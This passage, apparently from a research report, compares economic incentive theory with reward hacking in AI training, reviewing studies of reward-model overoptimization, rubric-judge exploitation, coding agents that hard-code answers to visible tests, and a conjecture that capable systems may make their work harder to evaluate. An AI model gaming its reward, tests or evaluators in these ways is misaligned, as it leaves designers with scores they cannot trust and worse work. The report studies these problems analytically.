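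Coverage may well fall in this way, but that doesn't imply that the damage rises. Wang and Huang rely on their first result, which shows that some distortion exists, not that it increases as coverage shrinks. In their model, the index of an unscored quality is 1 − λ however many tools there are. If the evaluation scored nothing, every effective weight would be (1 − λ)wᵢ, and the system would divide its effort exactly as the designer wanted. A fixed price has the same effect on the home contractor, whose willingness to follow the homeowner's wishes plays the role of the absorbed objective.

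The table shows how much of the best possible total is lost when λ is 0.5, all qualities are equally important and quality again rises with the square root of effort. In the middle column, the evaluation rewards each scored quality at its true value. In the last column, total reward stays the same as coverage falls, so it is concentrated on fewer qualities.

| Share of qualities scored | Loss with a fixed reward for each scored quality | Loss with a fixed total reward |
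|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 5% | 11% |
| 33% | 6% | 18% |
| 10% | 4% | 45% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 80% |

Wang and Huang's conclusion therefore depends on how strong the reward for the scored qualities becomes as coverage falls, which their assumptions do not specify. They suggest a good test, which is to give the same model different numbers of tools and measure the qualities that the evaluation ignores.

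Wang and Huang also consider the objection that one overall score could judge a system's whole performance. They answer that a single number gives feedback on only one dimension, so it must miss nearly all the qualities. But if the score equaled the designer's true objective, rᵢ would equal wᵢ for every quality, every index would be 1, and nothing would be distorted. The angle formula gives the same result for any perfectly congruent measure. Wang and Huang's own method of calculating the index also assumes that one reward model can respond to many qualities at once.

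A weakness of using a single score is that when it falls, the designer can't tell which quality got worse. If the score gives the qualities the wrong relative weights, she also can't correct them by rewarding it more or less. No real score matches the true objective exactly, but the number of scores used doesn't show how close any one of them comes.

Wang and Huang conjecture, without claiming a proof, that a capable enough system will put effort into making its work harder to evaluate. The multitask models in this report do not allow for this, because their agents can respond to the performance measure but cannot change it.

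### Where the match fails

A bonus costs the employer money and exposes the worker to risk. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) keeps part of this arrangement for AI agents: the principal's payments reduce her own gains, and effort reduces the agent's payoff. In ordinary training, the designer gives up nothing by awarding reward, and the system needs no compensation for an uncertain score. There is therefore no risk premium, which is the main reason noise weakens incentives in the economic models. Kleinberg and Raghavan's model also has no risk aversion. The arguments against rewarding punctuality and for paying less on a distorted measure still apply, because neither depends on risk aversion.

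A trained system also can't turn down the job, so a designer could impose penalties that no employee would accept. But she doesn't get the information that resignations provide.

The largest difference is that training forms the agent's preferences, which a contract takes as given. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that human agents come with their own goals, while a designer sets the AI's goal. They still expect a conflict once training has started with the wrong reward. When a bonus ends, a worker has no reason to keep chasing it, but a system may keep the habits a reward produced after the reward is removed. The designer then has to retrain it or return to an earlier version. Wang and Huang's model leaves this out because it holds fixed both the alignment gap and the objective the system has learned, though training on the evaluation could change either.

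### Limiting optimisation

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, a designer can't weaken incentives by shrinking all the rewards in proportion. The student always uses his whole effort budget, so halving every weight leaves his choices unchanged. Smaller rewards would matter only if something discouraged effort, as tiredness does for a worker.

Developers often add such a pull. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a language model on a score learned from people's ratings and penalise it for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) explain why this helps in *Correlated Proxies*. They call the earlier behaviour the base policy and describe a proxy by its correlation, r, with the true reward under that policy. They define reward hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy.

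The reasoning takes three steps. Express both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy. The proxy is then r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is unrelated to the true reward. When the system changes its behaviour, the average of the remainder can rise by at most √χ², where χ² measures how far the system's mix of situations and actions has moved from the base policy. Therefore:

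gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy − √(1 − r²) × √χ²) / r

If r is 0.8 and the proxy rises by 0.9 when √χ² is 1, the true reward must rise by at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or about 0.38. If r were 0.6, the guaranteed gain would be only 0.17. If the system moved further, so that √χ² was 3 and the proxy rose by 1.5, no gain would be guaranteed even with r at 0.8. The best penalty for moving away from the base policy is therefore proportional to √(1 − r²), as *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also states, so the system should stay closer to that policy when the proxy is worse.

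The penalty closely resembles a muted incentive. It acts as the cost of effort, with the base policy as baseline effort, and strengthening it has the same effect as lowering the incentive rate. Under a very strong penalty, the system behaves as it did before, like an employee on a fixed wage. The penalty also helps with the earlier problem that a measure can stop being informative once it is rewarded, because the guarantee weakens as behaviour moves away from the conditions in which the designer checked the proxy.

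The penalty discourages every kind of change, including improvements in unscored qualities, whereas Holmström and Milgrom's remedy, like Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's advice about the self-driving car, weakens the reward for one task only. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) comes closer to this kind of contract design. It models a designer who chooses the reward first, expecting the system to exploit it, so the best reward may differ from her best estimate of what she wants.

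Stopping training early is another limit on optimisation. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the angle between the proxy and the true reward, much as Baker did for performance measures. If the angle is below 90 degrees, optimising the proxy almost always raises the true reward at first. But the range of possible behaviours is bounded, and when training reaches the boundary, it has to change direction. After that, a higher proxy reward may mean a lower true reward. The true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 simulated cases. The simulations used small artificial environments with randomly drawn rewards, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens in large systems. They do show that an imperfect proxy often does no such harm.

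Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, propose limiting the system's capabilities. In their model, a system that behaves at random is useless but safe, while a very capable one that pursues a fixed, imperfect goal about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe. To prevent this through the goal alone, the designer would have to supply an impractical amount of information about what she wants. Limiting capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results. Muted pay can achieve something similar with a worker, but it does so by changing how hard he tries. A homeowner cannot make her contractor less skilful, and she would rarely want to.

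### Is it the closest formal analogue?

The multitask model may well be the closest analogue in economics to a machine learning reward that leaves out a quality competing with the scored ones for limited resources. It explains which qualities will suffer and, unlike the other models here, supports rewarding something less even when the designer can measure it perfectly well. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model shares its structure but has no wage and no cost of effort, so it can't show how strong a reward should be.

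The claim is weaker for reward hacking in general. Baker's model of a distorted measure better fits the boat that circled its targets, because the boat earned points for the wrong actions rather than neglecting one task for another that the designer also wanted. The models of Laidlaw, Karwowski and their colleagues are more useful for deciding how far to optimise a proxy. Marklund and colleagues address a danger that grows with the agent's ability and is largely missing from the economic models of pay.

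The 1991 remedy also requires an agent that does useful work without the reward. A system trained from scratch, such as one that starts a video game by pressing buttons at random, is like the teacher who dislikes every hour, and it would learn nothing without a reward. A language model that can answer questions, write code and follow instructions before this training begins is closer to the home contractor, so a designer who strengthens the reward for what she can score risks losing more useful work.

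## Experiments on AI systems trained on imperfect measures

A language model that already gives useful answers could get worse if its designer rewards only what she can score. To find out whether it does, researchers have to grade it both on the measure that training rewards and on what they wanted. A drop in overall quality wouldn't be enough to show effort substitution, because quality can also fall when the measure rewards the wrong actions. Testing for substitution requires a direct measure of some quality the reward leaves out, taken both with and without the reward, like the inspectors' counts of mistakes in the Chinese factories.

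### Optimising a stand-in for human judgement

Human ratings are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy models on its comparisons of pairs of answers, then optimised language models against the proxies. Because the gold model could grade any answer, they could track its score alongside the proxy score. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

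Let d be how far the system has moved from its original behaviour (the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities). Gao and colleagues found that the gain in the gold score follows one of two formulas, depending on the method:

best-of-n sampling: d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

Here a and b depend on the proxy. In best-of-n sampling, the system writes n answers and the designer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score peaks halfway to the point where optimisation has erased the whole gain under the first formula, and 37% of the way there under the second. The researchers chose the first formula from tests with n up to 1,000, and it still fitted when they raised n to 60,000.

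Ordinary noise can't explain why the gold score peaks and then falls. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent noise in which extreme values were rare, picking answers with high proxy scores would still raise the gold score, though by less than the proxy score. With equal variances, each point of proxy gain would bring half a point of real gain. A decline requires either noise with frequent extreme values or a proxy that scores worse answers higher, which is distortion. But the gold model gives each answer a single number, so the experiment can't show which qualities suffered.

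Gao and colleagues also tried penalising the system for moving away from its original behaviour, which resembles muting an incentive. For a given distance moved, the gold score was the same whatever the size of the penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. This matches the economic model with one distorted measure, in which a lower incentive rate makes the agent move less far but in the same direction. The researchers warn that the result may depend on their training settings.

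Starting with a better model mattered less than the theory might suggest. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same distance from the starting point. Training the proxy on more comparison data did help. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how far a designer should let a system move from its starting point for a given number of human comparisons.

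Correcting one known fault in a proxy may not help much. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model, and found that the same formula fitted. Because such training tends to favour long answers, the researchers added a correction for length, but it did not solve the problem and might have made it worse.

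### Answers graded against a checklist

Medical advice has no answer key, so developers often train models to give it using a rubric, a list of criteria for each question. A second model, the judge, decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on medical and science questions. They compared a weak judge with a stronger one and checked both against a panel of three leading models that applied the same rubrics.

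Under the weak judge, the reward climbed while the panel's score levelled off. Early in training on the medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that the judge had newly credited. By the end, it rejected 65%. Typically the judge had credited a two-part requirement when the answer met only half of it, or had credited something the answer only implied. Under the stronger judge, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 28% in both subjects, with no upward trend.

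These errors concern how the judge applies the rubric. To study what the rubric leaves out, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three leading models to compare the original and trained systems without a rubric. In the medical run with the stronger judge, both kinds of grading produced a clear majority on 432 questions. On 304 of them, the panel preferred the trained system when it used the rubric and the original when it didn't.

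| Quality, rated from 1 to 7 | Before training | After training | Change on HealthBench questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −0.24 |

The last column comes from HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions that the model had not trained on.

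A test of the multitask theory needs this kind of evidence, which tracks individual qualities that the reward neglected. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that an answer could meet by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only about 9% went to avoiding errors and unwanted content. After training, the model met 42.5% of the criteria for including something, up from 27.6%, and slightly fewer of the criteria for avoiding errors and unwanted content.

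The results fit effort substitution less well than the table suggests. Answers nearly tripled in length, and the graders rated factual correctness partly by counting false claims, so a longer answer scores worse even if each claim is as reliable as before. When the model's answers to a given question met more of the "contains something" criteria, they made more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. The model may just have learned to write more, without taking less care over facts.

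Adding material also makes an answer more complete but less concise, so the two tasks conflict even without a shortage of time or computation. On HealthBench, answers grew by a factor of only 1.7 and the ratings fell less, as this explanation would predict. Under either explanation the designer got worse answers, but the mechanism resembles Baker's distorted measure as much as it resembles the home contractor example.

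The rubrics also scored the neglected qualities to some extent, because a few criteria penalised errors. The graders were AI models, although their verdicts on individual criteria agreed with those of medical and scientific experts about as well as experts agree with each other. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once and describe the link between the rubrics' structure and the decline as a correlation.

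In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models using a weak judge that graded answers against rubrics. They regularly graded answers to new questions with both that judge and a stronger one that cost 20 times as much. On science questions, the stronger judge's score for their largest model fell by more than 21 points from its peak within 600 training steps. By then, every answer ran up to the length limit, and the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. Because the answers couldn't get any longer, this padding took the place of content, just as time spent on one task takes time from another.

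### Attempts to limit the damage

Yang and colleagues removed a random 30% or 50% of the criteria from the reward at each training step, a method similar to the economists' coin toss between formulas. They always evaluated the system on the full rubric. On science questions, the largest model's score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half of the criteria removed, compared with 21.5 points without removal. Averaged over the last 200 steps, removing criteria raised the score by 7 points on science questions and 2 on medical ones.

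The method doesn't depend on risk aversion. Suppose one answer leads its rivals by four points on a single criterion, and another leads by one point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has an even chance of counting, both answers lead by two points on average. But the first leads by either four points or none, while the second usually leads by one to three. The model learns more slowly from the more erratic signal, so it picks up a trick that satisfies one criterion less easily than a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

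The gains are modest. Removing 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than removing none, and removing 50% brought no gain on medical questions with the smallest model. Each setting had a single training run. The method also cannot help with a quality that no criterion mentions, because that quality earns no reward whichever criteria remain.

Designers can also stop training earlier if they can tell when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that requires no outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. As training succeeds, the two likelihoods converge. Under the weak judge, they stopped converging within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, while the judge's score gave no useful warning. Under the stronger judge, they kept converging to the end, although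 graders without the rubric thought the answers had become worse. The signal detects mistakes in applying a rubric but not gaps in the rubric itself.

A stronger judge helps more. According to one of the graders, overall quality on medical questions fell by 2.26 points on the seven-point scale under the weak judge and by 0.95 under the stronger one. On science questions it fell by 1.65 and 0.31, respectively. The designer might also repair the rubric before training, as *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes. But she can't reward what the rubric leaves out unless she knows what that is, and it is easier to list the facts a good answer should contain than all the ways an answer can mislead.

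### Coding agents and the tests they can see

An agent that writes software usually works until it passes a set of tests. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) built 30 programming tasks, from a small data reader to an entire operating system, each with two sets of tests. The agent could see the first set, which tested individual features. A hidden set checked whether the features worked together, which the written specification also required. In a database task, for example, the visible tests might cover sorting and filtering separately, while the hidden tests combined them.

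Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely. One leading agent scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones, whichever search method it used. Giving agents more attempts did not reliably close the gap. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size, though program size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

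Larger programs had fewer visible tests relative to their size. Based on averages reported by Zhao and colleagues, the smallest tasks had about 10 visible tests per thousand lines of the reference program, while the largest had about one.

They call any gap between the two scores reward hacking, which is too broad, because an agent that honestly tries to build an operating system and can't would also pass simple tests and fail demanding ones. Some programs did merely store the answers to the visible tests. Weaker models had larger gaps, which would be expected whether the cause was reward hacking or lack of ability. The experiment also had no comparison group of agents that worked from the specification without visible tests, so it can't show that the tests drew effort away from making the features work together.

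*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents contest-style programming problems in a setting that made cheating easy. Hidden tests only slightly improved the detection of cheating, while a language model that judged the agents' work did very well in clear cases. These results may differ from SpecBench's because a short contest problem has few features that need to work together.

### Code that scores well on one quality

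A program can pass its tests and still be slow, insecure or hard to read. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, reviewed 628 studies of techniques meant to improve such qualities and found that only 70 measured any quality besides the one the technique targeted. Nearly three in ten of the reported improvements came with no information about whether the code still worked. Most of these studies therefore could not have detected effort substitution.

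Kadam also compared ten techniques on four models, allowing each technique the same number of model calls. In one technique, the model repeatedly revised its code in response to a static analyser, a program that looks for suspect patterns without running the code. A simple alternative was to write several versions and pick the best using a ranking that included the analyser's findings. Repeated revision beat this alternative only on the number of problems the analyser counted, and a model that judged the code rated the revised versions lower, whichever of the four models had written them.

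The evidence that correctness suffered is weaker. On one popular benchmark, repeated revision lowered the pass rate by up to 9.94 points. But on problems from contests held after the models' training data ended, no technique had a detectable effect on correctness. Kadam concludes that much of the loss is specific to the benchmark, whose problems probably appeared in the training data.

One remedy is to score more qualities. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) trained code-writing models on a weighted sum of test results and a security scanner's findings. On a small set of prompts, only one version passed any tests while also satisfying the scanner. A pilot this small shows little about how well the approach would work at scale, and the scanner's findings are also a proxy for security.

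### Agents that share a reward

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, took a prediction directly from economics. An agent can earn 0.35 points by answering its own question. Or it can give that up and pay a further cost, k, to discover a hazard facing another agent, which lets the team succeed. Team success is worth 1 point, of which the agent receives a share, s. Helping therefore pays the agent only if

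s > 0.35 + k

When k is 0.10, the boundary is 0.45. An agent whose share is 0.40 loses 0.05 by helping, although the team's success is worth 0.55 more than what the agent gives up.

Three models switched close to the predicted boundary at nine different costs. The average error in s was 0.013 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.024 for Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.030 for Claude Opus 4.8. Sol never helped when it would lose 0.05 by helping and always helped when it would gain 0.05. Other models departed from the boundary. Claude Fable 5 helped in 98% of the cases where helping lost it points, even though it identified the higher-scoring option correctly every time Malenfant asked. Opus helped in 46% of such cases overall but in only 15% just below the boundary, so a model that fits closely near the boundary can behave quite differently elsewhere.

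The experiment tests Holmström's model of moral hazard in teams rather than the multitask model. In the team model, several people share one output while each bears the full cost of his own effort. Malenfant varied the agent's share of the output, not how well each activity could be measured. Malenfant also stated the payoffs in the AI models' instructions, whereas a reward in training changes the model itself.

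Another part of the study is closer to a proxy problem. An automated method rewrote one model's instructions to raise its score in the full game. Team success rose from 22% to 100%, but the model checked for hazards in only 0.3% of cases, down from 51%, because checking lowered the score and earned no credit in itself. The new instructions relied instead on an accidental pattern in the game that gave away the hazards. When Malenfant changed the pattern, team success fell to 12.5% in one version and to zero in another.

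### Predictions without a direct test

None of these experiments tests Wang and Huang's claim that more tools make unscored qualities worse. SpecBench comes closest, because as programs grow, possible interactions between features increase faster than the tests that check them. But larger programs are also harder to write, and Zhao and colleagues did not vary the number of tools. The test Wang and Huang suggest would also need a version without the reward, to check whether extra tools simply make the work harder.

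No one in these studies has calculated a distortion index before training and then checked which qualities declined. Mahmoud and colleagues had what they needed to do this, but they classified the rubrics' criteria to explain a decline they had already found. A prediction made before training would be more convincing, especially if it also named a quality that would not decline.

The remedy proposed in 1991, weakening the reward for a well-measured task, is still largely untested on AI systems. In a rubric experiment, a designer could keep the accurate criteria for completeness and vary only their weight relative to a broad score for overall quality. Under the theory, the best weight would be lower than the value of completeness alone would justify, and lower still for a model that already wrote concise, relevant answers before training began.
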